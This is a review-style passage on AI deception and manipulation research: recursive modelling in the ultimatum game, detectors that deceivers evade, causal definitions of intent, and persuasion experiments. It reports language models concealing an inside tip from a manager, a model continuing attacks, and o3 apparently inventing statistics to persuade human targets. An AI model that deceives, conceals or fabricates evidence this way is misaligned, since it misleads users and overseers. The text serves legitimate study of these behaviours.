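The target holds a false belief in a given round if it considers some other type of opponent at least as likely as the true one. A depth 0 receiver facing a depth 1 sender always meets this definition, because it gives the true type no probability. In practice, Alon and colleagues compare the random type with the two threshold types, which is more informative. The measure still does not show who caused the false belief, since a receiver who started with a bad prior could hold the same belief about an honest sender.

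Regret measures what the false belief costs. For the deceived receiver, it is

regret = E[reward from the receiver's own choices] − E[reward from the choices of a receiver two layers deeper],

where the deeper receiver can see through the trick. A negative number means a loss. In terms of the comparisons used for the sales agent, regret sets the outcome against something like full information, and not against no influence.

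The receiver can never observe what it would have earned by modeling the other agent more deeply, so Alon and colleagues estimate its regret using the reward it expected under its false belief instead. In the invented game, the receiver expects 0.5 per round, or 6 over the 12 rounds. It gets only 0.1 in 11 of those rounds and earns 1.6 in total, so its estimated regret is 1.6 − 6 = −4.4.

The estimated regret can be far from the true regret. In Dayan's account of the game, a receiver at depth 2 also accepts everything, even though it sees through the sender's act. It knows that a depth 1 sender will ignore refusals in order to keep up the act, so it has no better reply. If the same is true of the 12-round game, the deeper receiver would also get 1.6, and the true regret would be zero rather than the estimated −4.4.

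Estimated regret can also be too low. If a seller convinces a buyer that a very high price is fair and then charges it, the buyer gets what it expected. The estimated regret is therefore zero, although a buyer who knew the market would have paid less.

### Why the receiver cannot work it out

The receiver considers only senders that do not model receivers. Bayes' rule moves probability between hypotheses an agent already has, so no evidence can lead the receiver to conclude that the sender is modeling it.

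Making the list longer cannot remove the problem completely. To represent a depth 1 sender, the receiver would have to represent a mind that contains a model of the receiver. To model every possible opponent correctly, it would also have to model opponents that model the receiver in full, including the receiver's model of them. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the impossibility of doing this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and to the proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine for any given program whether it will stop.

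Alon and colleagues go too far when they conclude that shallower agents "are doomed to be manipulated". The logical result implies that an agent's list of possible opponents will always omit some opponent, but not that any particular trick must succeed. The receiver failed in the ultimatum game because its designers listed only three possible senders for it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's framework allows simple rules of behaviour as models, so a designer could add a fourth sender that opens high and then cuts its offers. The receiver would recognise the pattern without representing the reasoning behind it. A deeper sender could then simulate the improved receiver and look for another way to deceive it.

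Another restriction, purely a design choice, is that Alon and colleagues' agents consider only opponents exactly one layer below themselves, while Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's agents consider every lower layer. Neither restriction applies to the judge in the courtroom example, who knows the prosecutor's scheme.

### Noticing that something is wrong

Even when a receiver can't explain a sender's behaviour, it can notice that none of its explanations fit. Alon and colleagues give the receiver a detector that runs two checks on each type of sender on the receiver's list.

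The detector first checks whether the offers look typical of that type. It simulates many senders of the type, then compresses each simulated list of offers and the real list with an ordinary file-compression program. A long run of identical low offers compresses much more than random offers do. The detector then checks whether the receiver's total reward is within the range that the simulated senders produce. If a type fails either check, the detector rules it out for the rest of the game.

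Unlike Bayes' rule, the second check detects the sender that offers 0.5 and then 0.1 every time. After six rounds, a random sender is as likely to have produced this exact sequence of offers as any other, so the sequence alone is not evidence against the sender being random. But the receiver has only 1 unit instead of the expected 3, and a random sender gives that little in only about 1 game in 220.

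Once the receiver has ruled out every type in its model, it stops relying on that model and switches to a defensive policy. In the ultimatum game, it refuses every offer until the end. Both players then lose everything they could still have earned, and the policy is useful mainly as a threat. With one pair of settings, the defence cut the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. Many settings drove away the sender with a threshold of 0.5, because the offers that would pass the checks were not worth making.

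The threat works only if the sender knows about it. Dayan reports that the sender earned about three times as much as the receiver without the defence, and that the ratio fell much closer to one when the sender knew of the threat. If the sender did not know, it tried the trick, the receiver retaliated, and both earned far less.

The threat also has to be believable. A receiver who refuses an offer of 0.1 gives up money, just as a judge in a single trial loses by acquitting someone who is probably guilty. Alon and colleagues avoid this problem by building the retaliation into the receiver's policy, so the receiver cannot back out.

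### The same defence in a zero-sum game

Alon and colleagues also tested the detector in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss. Chance selects one of two games, which the players then repeat for 12 rounds. One player picks a row and the other a column. Suppose the row player knows which game it is, while the column player has to infer it from the rows it sees. The numbers are the row player's gains, and the column player loses the same amounts:

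| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A row player at depth −1 assumes that the column player chooses at random. In game 1, it expects an average payoff of 2 from the top row and 0.67 from the bottom row, so it plays the top row. In game 2, it plays the bottom row. A column player at depth 0 who sees the top row played infers that the game is game 1 and picks the middle column, which gives the row player a payoff of zero.

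At depth 1, the row player can exploit this inference. In game 1 it starts with the bottom row, so the column player infers game 2 and picks the left column, and the row player gains 4. The two players' rewards then differed by 7 points on average. But a column player at depth 2 recognises the bluff and picks the right column while the row player is still on the bottom row, so the row player loses 2.

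Alon and colleagues gave the detector to the bluffer, the row player. Its reward check is useless here because the players learn their rewards only at the end, but it can still flag the column player's choices, which are not typical of a depth 0 player. Once it does, the row player switches to the row with the best worst case. In game 1 that is the top row, which cannot bring less than 0, while the bottom row can bring −2. An honest player would have chosen the same row. The column player answers with the middle column, and both get zero.

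The defensive policy is easier to justify in this game than in the ultimatum game. Here it guarantees the row player a minimum payoff, whereas a receiver who refuses every offer in the ultimatum game gets nothing.

### False alarms and informed deceivers

Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of detector settings. The strict ones also flagged senders that really were random, and the receiver lost money by refusing their offers. No single combination was best against the random sender and both deceivers. Some combinations reduced the receiver's reward from the low-threshold deceiver by more than half.

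In the invented game, suppose the receiver rules out the random type whenever the total it has received is in the lowest 5% of what random senders give. A deceiver who wants to last all 12 rounds must then give about 4.2 units, up from 1.6. The trade-off is that the receiver also wrongly rejects more than 5% of random senders, because it checks after every round and never reinstates a type.

An alarm can have causes other than deception. The receiver may misjudge how common each type is, or the sender may have made a mistake. Even a sender who gives more than expected can set off the reward check. Alon and colleagues suggest that an oversensitive detector could produce something like paranoia in people who do not overthink others' motives.

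In their simulations, the deceiver knows exactly how the detector works and can predict when it will react, so it varies its offers to make them compress badly and gives just enough to keep the total within range. The low-threshold sender kept this up until the next acceptable offer was no longer worth making, and then let the detector end the game. The defence therefore leaves the sender's type hidden, and Alon and colleagues acknowledge that it encourages the sender to learn a new deception. But it makes deception less profitable, because a sender that passes for random has to give away almost as much as a random sender would. The protection therefore depends on how little a sender can give away while imitating a type on the receiver's list. If the list included a type that always offers 0.1 and never responds to refusals, a deceiver could imitate that type and give away very little.

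### The price of depth

Each extra layer of modeling multiplies the computation required. According to Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, an agent that considers *M* models at each of *l* layers must solve on the order of *M* to the power *l* ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per layer, that is 10 POMDPs for one layer and 1,000 for three. Each POMDP is itself hard to solve, and no algorithm can solve all of them when the number of steps is unlimited.

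Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, approximate the full set of nested beliefs with a random sample at each layer. Keeping track of beliefs then takes less computation, but the agent still has to compare just as many possible plans.

Extra layers of modeling may not be worth the effort. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) limits its agents to two layers of beliefs about others' beliefs because earlier work found that deeper reasoning brought little further benefit.

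Modeling the other agent too deeply can even leave an agent worse off. Dayan describes a receiver at depth 2 who meets a simple threshold sender at depth −1. The receiver could have raised this sender's offers by refusing low ones. But it assumes that it faces a depth 1 sender, who would ignore refusals, so it accepts every offer and earns less than a depth 0 receiver would. An agent therefore needs to know how deeply the other side thinks, and a depth 2 agent that considered every lower depth would at least have included the right type of sender among the possibilities.

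### How well this describes people

Newspaper competitions offer some evidence about how deeply people reason. Each reader picks a number up to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects an average of 50 should pick 33, and someone who expects everyone else to pick 33 should pick 22. Dayan recounts that when the Financial Times ran the competition, about 1,500 readers entered, and their answers clustered at 33 and 22. The average was about 19 and the winning number was 13. Readers who repeated the reasoning until they reached a number at or near 0 lost, because too few others had done the same.

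The clusters suggest that many people reason one or two steps ahead. But participants only guess a number, so the competition gives no evidence that they track a particular person's changing beliefs over many rounds.

In experiments with a repeated trust game, an investor receives $20 in each of ten rounds and can send some of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends, and the trustee decides how much to return. Dayan and his collaborators fitted a nested model to this game. It predicted investments reasonably well when both players were healthy volunteers. When the trustee had borderline personality disorder, a condition that can make relationships unstable under stress, the model overestimated investment because some investors suddenly stopped sending anything.

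The model fitted better once the researchers added irritation, which rises when a player gets back less than expected and makes the player less cooperative. Irritation resembles the detector because an irritated investor reacts to a disappointing return without having to explain it. But the researchers added it after seeing where the first model failed, so the better fit is weaker support than a successful prediction would have been.

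The sender in the ultimatum simulations also knew the receiver's depth, the types of sender the receiver considered possible, and how randomly the receiver chose. Nobody knows all of this about a real person, and without it the trick can backfire. A person who has never considered that offers might be random may take a generous first offer as a sign that the sender can afford more, and refuse anything lower.

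## When does a machine intend to deceive or manipulate?

The deceivers in the ultimatum game clearly planned to mislead, because their designers had given them a model of the target and a way to plan with it. Nobody can look up a language model's plans in this way. When it misleads someone, the cause may be a plan, a habit from training or chance. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives the extreme case of a system that flips two coins to determine whether it announces that it will trade on inside information and whether it announces that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of its statements describe a cover-up, though nothing in the system chose to mislead anyone.

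A behavioural definition of intent depends on how a system would act if circumstances were different, so applying it doesn't require reading the system's inner states. For example, a system that intends to deceive would have no reason to hide something the user had already found out, whereas a system that chose what to say by flipping coins would act the same way whatever the user knew.

*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) starts from a philosophical definition of deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not believe to be true. It then defines belief and intention in terms of behaviour alone.

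### A game of bluff

A structural causal game is a causal influence diagram with several agents. Each decision node and utility node belongs to one agent, and each agent chooses a policy to maximise its own expected utility.

In Ward and colleagues' example, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows which, but the target does not. The signaller defends or retreats, the target sees this, and the target then decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 if the target holds off, plus 1 for doing what suits its type, which is defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. In each cell, the signaller's payoff comes first:

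| Signaller | Target holds off | Target attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, defends | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Strong, retreats | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Weak, defends | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Weak, retreats | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the target attacks only signallers that retreat. A weak signaller then gets 2 by defending and 1 by retreating, so it bluffs. A strong one defends anyway. Since every signaller defends, the target learns nothing from seeing a defence. Its best choice is to hold off, which is right 90% of the time. Neither side can gain by changing its policy alone, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium.

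### Belief, intention and deception

On this definition, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had seen that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently had it seen that the proposition was false. The target holds off, as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong, but it would have attacked had it seen that the signaller was weak. The target therefore believes that the signaller is strong, and this belief is false when the signaller is weak.

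An agent intends the outcomes that give it sufficient reason to choose its policy over an alternative. An outcome meets this condition if guaranteeing it would make the alternative at least as good for the agent as its policy. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. Bob would not light the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

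Formally, let π be the agent's policy and π̂ the alternative. The agent intends the outcomes Y if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y as it would be under π],

and if no smaller set of outcomes would be enough. The last condition keeps out side effects such as the car. It also applies to circumstances, so an agent can intend an outcome in some situations and not in others.

In the game, the alternative to bluffing is an honest policy of defending when strong and retreating when weak. The signaller's average payoffs are:

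- bluffing: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9
- honesty: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8
- honesty, if the target never attacks: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.0

Bluffing does better than honesty only because it prevents an attack, so the signaller intends the target not to attack. It intends this only when it is weak, because a strong signaller would not have been attacked under the honest policy either.

One agent deceives another about a proposition if three conditions hold:

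1. It intentionally causes the target's decision.
2. The target believes the proposition, and the proposition is false.
3. The agent does not itself believe the proposition.

A weak signaller that bluffs meets all three. It meets the third because it defends whether it is strong or weak. Bluffing raises its average payoff by 0.1 and lowers the target's from 1 to 0.9.

The conditions exclude two kinds of innocent mistake. A submarine that honestly reports the position of a minefield does not deceive another submarine that mishears the message, because it did not intend the resulting error. A tennis umpire who sincerely but wrongly calls a ball "in" does not deceive anyone either, because the call does not meet the third condition.

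### What the diagram can rule out

The 2024 paper proves that, for an agent with a single decision, intention and an instrumental control incentive have the same graphical test. Both require a path from the decision through the outcome to the agent's utility. If the diagram is right, a designer who cuts that path removes both the incentive and the possibility of intent.

In an earlier version of the theory, *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) prove that no agent has an incentive to deceive a target about something the target observes directly. That version defined deception without referring to belief or intention. Its test was whether the target would have acted differently had it known the truth, so it also covered deception as a side effect. The 2023 version narrowed the definition by adding intent.

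### Tests on trained agents

In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) trained signallers in two small games. In the game of bluff, an ordinary signaller learned to bluff. A signaller trained with a path-specific objective, which removed its reward for influencing the target, learned the honest policy.

In the second game, the signaller sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a message, and the target bets on the number. Usually the signaller profits when the target is right, but one time in ten it profits more if the target picks the next number up. The signaller can earn something only by influencing the target, so it learned nothing when trained with a path-specific objective. Sahbane and colleagues' alternative, called shielding, checks whether each new policy meets the definition of deception and rejects it if it does. With shielding, the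 signaller learned to report the true number every time. But the check went through every possible situation, which is feasible only in tiny games, and the target's policy was fixed.

Such a check needs the agent's utility function, which outsiders may not have. The 2024 paper adds a version that needs only behaviour, in which an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy once the outcome is guaranteed. The paper applies this to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. Agents trained on levels with the coin always at the far end kept running to the end even when researchers put the coin right in front of them, so getting the coin was not, by itself, their reason for running. Agents trained with coins in varied places changed course, so they intended to get the coin.

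Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana, but continued when the user mentioned an apple. It therefore intended to make the user say "banana", though this intention came straight from its instructions.

The test worked less well in another case, where GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was until the user named the explosive, or that the added sentence shifted its priorities from being helpful to being harmless. Either way, the sentence was supposed only to guarantee that the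 user knew how to make the explosive, but it also affected how GPT-4 handled the request. These were single demonstrations, so they show how to apply the test but not how often GPT-4 has such intentions.

The behavioural test has been proven to match the original definition only for an agent that chooses an optimal policy in every changed environment and departs from its usual policy only when another policy does strictly better. Language models at best approximate such an agent.

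### What later researchers kept

Later studies of language models often cite the definition but drop its most demanding parts. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) cites it but takes no position on what models believe, and looks for behaviour that could mislead. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, leaves out intention and focuses on whether a signal systematically produces false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the signaller's favour.

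Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that catching strategic deceivers requires considering intention. They compare a poker player's bluff with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may just have learned that whining opens doors. Continuing to whine at a plainly sceptical owner suggests a habit. They recommend similar experiments on language models, changing what the model believes and checking whether its actions change accordingly.

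Shkolnikov ran an experiment in which two open-weight models played a trading system that had acted on an inside tip. A manager then asked whether the system had received any non-public information. In one version the manager knew nothing about the tip, and in the other she had already seen it. The preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when she did not know, as one would expect if misleading her were part of the reason for concealing. But the effect depended heavily on how the question was worded. Positively framed questions produced differences of 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen, while negatively framed ones produced differences of only 8 points and 1 point.

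Telling the models that their objective was to maximise returns also increased concealment, even when concealment would forfeit the gains. This is hard to explain if the models were pursuing that objective. Shkolnikov treats the result as exploratory because the models did not reliably represent the payoffs.

Shkolnikov concludes that even good evidence of a deceptive mechanism does not show whether the objective came from the prompt, from training or from the model itself. Ward and colleagues' definition of deception does not depend on where the objective came from, so it also covers an agent that deceives on someone else's instructions.

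### Is acting as if the same as believing?

The signaller in the game knows whether it is strong or weak, but it defends either way, so by the behavioural test it has no belief about which it is. Ward and colleagues say they equate belief with acceptance, which philosophers use for acting as though something were certain. They argue that acceptance is what matters when agents try to influence each other's behaviour.

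Acceptance can be far from belief in the ordinary sense. The judge in the courtroom example convicts when the probability of guilt is exactly 0.5, and so counts as believing that the defendant is guilty. The target in the game of bluff correctly puts the chance of a strong signaller at 90%, and counts as having a false belief only because the definition turns that probability into a yes or no. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a continuous measure might be more precise.

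The third condition is also weak because it requires only that the deceiver not hold the belief. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, holds that a deceiver must privately have an accurate picture of the facts. A program that repeats a slogan whether or not it is true can meet Ward and colleagues' condition but does not meet this requirement.

What an agent believes can even depend on which of its decisions one examines. When AISI's researchers told Mythos 5 that the software maintainer was a real person, its answers changed but it kept attacking. An evaluator would conclude from the answers that it believed an attack would do harm, but from the attacks that it had no belief on the matter. The evaluator has to choose which decision matters, and here it is surely the decision to attack.

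Prompts also make it harder to tell whether a model intends to deceive, because they may change what it believes. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise, though it readily dropped roles that were more obviously fictional when asked. If Gemini had come to believe that it was Qwen, saying so was not deception.

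### Intent depends on the alternative

Ward and colleagues' 2024 paper describes a recommender whose user likes either comedy or drama, with equal probability. The recommender has access to this preference and can show either what the user likes or something addictive. The user watches in both cases. The recommender scores 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the recommender shows addictive content, with an expected score of 1, and the alternative is always to show comedy, with an expected score of 0.5. Guaranteeing that drama lovers watch would close the gap, so the recommender intends to make them watch. If the alternative is instead to show what the user likes, the two scores are already equal. The recommender then has no reason to prefer the addictive content, and by the definition it intends nothing by showing it.

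A finding of intent therefore depends on which alternatives are chosen for comparison. An honest policy can be defended as the natural comparison for deception, but the mathematics does not require this choice. An investigator who lists only bad alternatives can find intent in ordinary service, and a company can avoid such a finding by naming an equally profitable alternative. A reasonable safeguard is to state the alternatives before running the test and to include those that the system could have carried out.

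The meaning of "cause" raises the same problem. In the game of bluff, 90% of signallers are strong, so the target would hold off even if it could not see what the signaller did. The bluff produces the false belief if the alternative is honesty, but it changes nothing if the alternative is no signal.

### Deceiving with the truth

The definition does not require a false statement, or any statement at all. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) distinguishes three things that people often confuse. A lie is a message whose accepted meaning is false. A message is deceptive if another available message would have left the receiver with beliefs closer to the truth, and damaging if another would have led the receiver to a better decision. The sales agent that describes only plan A tells no lies, but its pitch is both deceptive and damaging in Sobel's sense, because the agent could have described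 plan B as well.

A literally true message can also mislead because of what listeners expect. If every referee calls average students excellent, readers will take an honest "average" as a warning. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) models a sender who faces one penalty for departing from the literal truth and another for distorting beliefs. Raising the first penalty makes reports less biased but also less informative, because words describe the facts imperfectly. Raising the second does the opposite. A court can check a statement against its accepted meaning, but to penalise deception it has to work out what the listener concluded.

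Ward and colleagues' three formal conditions also seem to fit the sales agent. It intends the customer to choose plan A. The customer acts as though A were better than B, which is false, and would choose B if they learned the truth. The agent would give the same pitch whichever plan was better, so it does not believe that A is better. But the customer already thought B was worse before the conversation. The philosophical definition requires the deceiver to cause the false belief, while the formal conditions require only that the target has one. The formal conditions therefore do not distinguish an agent that exploits an existing false belief from one that creates a new one.

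The definition does not cover other kinds of manipulation. The teenager who nags for a phone does not deceive the parent, because the nagging creates no false belief, but it is still manipulation on the pressure account. Intent is not enough to define manipulation, since a recommender that shows people what they like can also intend them to watch. A formal definition needs a further condition, and the obvious candidates are harm, covertness and damage to reasoning.

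Calculating harm requires the target's values and a default to compare the outcome with. When a weak signaller bluffs, the target loses 1 if the default is honesty and 0 if the default is no signal. Other people's actions complicate the calculation. Richens and colleagues point out that stealing from someone is harmful even if a third person reimburses the victim, so they measure direct harm separately from effects that occur through other people's actions. Applying this to a customer who buys a bad plan and later gets a refund requires knowing which events caused which.

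Covertness depends on what the target thinks the agent is doing. Structural causal games normally assume that everyone knows the game, so in equilibrium the target knows that weak signallers bluff and is unsure only of the signaller's type. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (2025) extends this kind of model so that each agent can be mistaken about the game and about what others believe. Modellers can then represent an unsuspecting target, but they still have to find out what a real target suspects.

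Covertness may also be the wrong condition for manipulation, because a guilt trip can be manipulative even when people recognise it. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) raises another objection, that defining manipulation as hidden encourages people to teach potential victims to spot it, when regulating the manipulator would be more appropriate.

Damage to reasoning is the hardest of the three to represent. In a structural causal game, the target chooses the best policy available to it, and no variable represents its reasoning, so the model cannot include damage to that reasoning. A modeller could add such a variable, but Carroll and colleagues warn that a person's beliefs and preferences are hard to separate, and that an AI system may not represent people in those terms at all.

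A behavioural test might measure whether the target's choice still responds to good reasons. After the sales pitch, the customer chooses plan A whether plan B is really worth 9 or 1, which looks like a failure to respond. But without the pitch, the customer would have chosen plan C whatever B was worth. The test therefore cannot distinguish a person whose reasoning has been damaged from a person who was never told B's value.

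## Do language models persuade by modelling the person?

The deceptive sender in the ultimatum game worked out what the receiver believed and chose offers that would change those beliefs. Language models also change what people believe. A model might do this by working out what a particular person thinks and what would persuade them, or it might write the kind of message that persuades most people.

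### Predicting a belief and planning to change it

In a classic test of theory of mind, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and someone moves the marble to a box. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief will say she will look in the basket. But a child could give the same answer by following the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, which requires no concept of belief.

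*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such predictions from planning theory of mind, which is the ability to plan how to change someone's beliefs and desires, based on an understanding of how these cause behaviour. For example, someone who wants a friend to become vegan might first find out whether the friend cares about animals or worries about cooking time. An associative theory of mind consists only of learned links between the signs people show and what they do. It may be enough for prediction, and also for persuasion if most people react alike.

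Language models can answer questions about written versions of Sally's story, but in several studies, small changes to the story made their answers much less reliable. Ordinary persuasion experiments can't show whether a model plans, because the model may succeed with a stock argument from its training data. Moore and colleagues therefore designed a game in which stock arguments should fail.

### A game that rewards asking first

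The game is called MindGames and is unrelated to Dayan's lecture of the same name. A persuader and a target discuss three policy proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or does not affect each of three attributes, which in one scenario are the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each attribute. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five.

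Each game is set up so that the target starts with proposal C and would choose B if fully informed. It chooses A, the persuader's favourite, only if it learns two particular facts and not the ones that favour B. Here is a constructed example with a target who likes all three attributes. An increase counts as 1 and a decrease as −1, and brackets mark the effects that the target doesn't know about:

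| | Safety | Speed | Trust | Value at the start | Value after the two facts | Value with full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | (+1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | (+1) | (+1) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | (−1) | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The persuader has to say that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety, while keeping quiet about B. Praising only A makes it only as appealing as C, and revealing everything leads the target to choose B. As with the sales agent, a target who chooses A does better than with no influence but worse than with full information.

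Revealing facts at random rarely works. Of the nine facts, two are necessary, two ruin the plan and five make no difference. If a persuader picks *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, its chance of success is

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracketed term is the chance that both necessary facts then come up. The result is highest, at 7.5%, when *n* = 6.

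### Persuading a bot

In the first experiment, the target was a bot that followed its assigned values exactly. It answered questions about what it knew and liked, but volunteered nothing and ignored rhetoric. If two proposals tied, it kept the one it had preferred first. The persuader could see the bot's knowledge and values in the "revealed" condition, but had to ask about them in the "hidden" condition.

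Moore and colleagues compared OpenAI's reasoning model o3 with a group of 124 people, with o3 and the group each playing about 200 games per condition. When the bot's mind was hidden, o3 succeeded in 6% of games, no better than chance, while people succeeded in 29%. When the bot's mind was revealed, o3 succeeded in 65% of games and people in 22%. People's results varied widely, with some winning every game they played and others winning none.

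In the hidden condition, o3 tended to argue before finding out the bot's preferences. In one game, it recommended a proposal by saying it would speed up development and raise public trust, both of which the bot disliked. o3 repeated this pitch twice and didn't ask how the bot felt about the two attributes until its fourth message.

o3 did well in the revealed condition, so it could often work out which facts to disclose once it had the bot's beliefs and values. Its main weakness was finding them out. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, had found the same weakness in an earlier OpenAI model, o1-preview. Hinting that it could ask questions did not help. But when the target's mind was hidden, its success rate rose to 60% if the researchers showed it a winning game, and to 80% if it had to choose explicitly between asking and disclosing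 at each turn. These variants covered only 20 games each, but they suggest that the model could use information about a target's mind and seldom tried to get it.

### Persuading people

In the second experiment, people took the bot's place. They role-played assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing the best proposal by those values. In the third, targets acted on their own values, which the researchers had estimated with a survey, so a persuader could also try to change what they cared about. The success rates in all three experiments were:

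| Target | People, mind hidden | o3, mind hidden | People, mind revealed | o3, mind revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| People playing a role | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own values | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

With human targets, o3 had the higher success rate in all four comparisons, but its lead was statistically significant only in the revealed condition. It achieved this while asking very little. In the hidden condition, the average numbers of questions and disclosed facts per game were:

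| Target | Questions by people | Facts from people | Questions by o3 | Facts from o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 6.1 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| People playing a role | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| People with their own values | 1.3 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 5.1 |

Human persuaders also asked far fewer questions once they were talking to people. Planning around what someone thinks and wants takes effort, and they may have done it only when nothing easier worked.

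Of the 413 role-play games, Moore and colleagues excluded 47 that were unfinished and 182 in which the target's first choice did not match the assigned values, leaving 184 for analysis. In the third experiment, they excluded 276 of 422 games for similar reasons, leaving 146. The 94% success rate represents 17 of 18 games, after they excluded 65 others in the same condition.

Targets made their first choice before they read any message, so the persuaders cannot have caused the mismatches. But the results cover only people whose choices already fitted the game's scoring. When the researchers put the mismatched games back in, o3 still beat human persuaders in the revealed condition of both experiments, and its lead in the hidden condition of the third experiment became significant. However, o3 no longer did significantly better in the revealed condition than in the hidden condition of the third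 experiment.

Persuasion did not always leave the target worse off. For each role-play game, Moore and colleagues calculated what the bot would have chosen given the same facts. People made the same choice 61% of the time and one that looked equally good 20% of the time. In the other 19%, their choice was actually better for them than the bot's. When two proposals looked equally good, the bot kept its original choice, while people may have gone along with the persuader. Sometimes the persuader's proposal was better for both sides.

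The bot's choice is a low standard, though, because the bot received the same selective facts. Targets could earn a dollar for each game in which they chose the best proposal, but their bonuses averaged nine cents, which suggests that they seldom chose it.

### Why did o3 succeed with people?

Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade people without planning theory of mind. o3 showed no evidence of such planning against the bot, and then persuaded people with the same approach of giving many facts and asking few questions. The experiments are stronger evidence that persuasion doesn't require this planning than that o3 can't do it. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that o3 may have failed against the bot because it had trouble planning over several steps or keeping track of information. It may also have been poorly prepared for such an uncooperative partner, since its training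 data consists mostly of cooperative conversation. The program that interpreted messages for the bot also missed 8 of 34 disclosures in a check by a human rater.

People may have been easier to persuade because they volunteered what they knew and wanted. A target who asks which proposal is best for the environment, for example, has already revealed a preference that the game hid from o3. But this can't be the whole explanation, because if o3 had used these clues to pick the right facts, the same facts would also have persuaded the bot. In the hidden role-play games, o3 succeeded 51% of the time, while the facts it gave would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time.

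Ties account for part of that gap. Moore and colleagues suggest that persuaders also exploited errors in reasoning or changed what targets valued. In the published conversations, o3 also appears to have invented evidence, which may explain more of the gap. In a game about school lunches, a target preferred a proposal that offered more choice. o3 replied that studies show too many options lead children to choose less healthy food and waste up to a fifth of trays, and the target began to change their mind. In a game about ocean energy, o3 described turbines turning at less than five revolutions per minute and raising biodiversity by more than 20%. The game specified only whether each proposal raised, lowered or did not affect three attributes, so o3 must have made these details up. The bot would have ignored them, but a person had no way to check them.

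### Producing beliefs through actions

o3 dates from April 2025, and Moore and colleagues tested no newer model. A June 2026 study did test newer ones, on a different task. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, had models produce beliefs in simulated characters without talking them into anything. A model could move characters between rooms, move objects, put them in containers or change their state. A goal might be that Liam falsely believes an object is still in the kitchen, or that he has a false belief about what Ava believes. To give Liam the first belief, the model can let him see the object in the kitchen, send him out and then move it.

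The study included 120 goals, each in five settings such as a hotel and a hospital. For every goal, Slater and colleagues also wrote a story in which it had been achieved and asked the models about the characters' beliefs. This allows a direct comparison between predicting beliefs and producing them. On the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs, the success rates calculated from their counts are:

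| Model | Answers every question correctly | Produces the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

Three of these models could usually say what the characters believed but failed at least half the time to produce those beliefs. GPT-5 did about equally well at both and was the only model to outperform the 40 human participants. In 74 cases it produced the beliefs after failing the corresponding questions, so its successes did not depend on answering them correctly.

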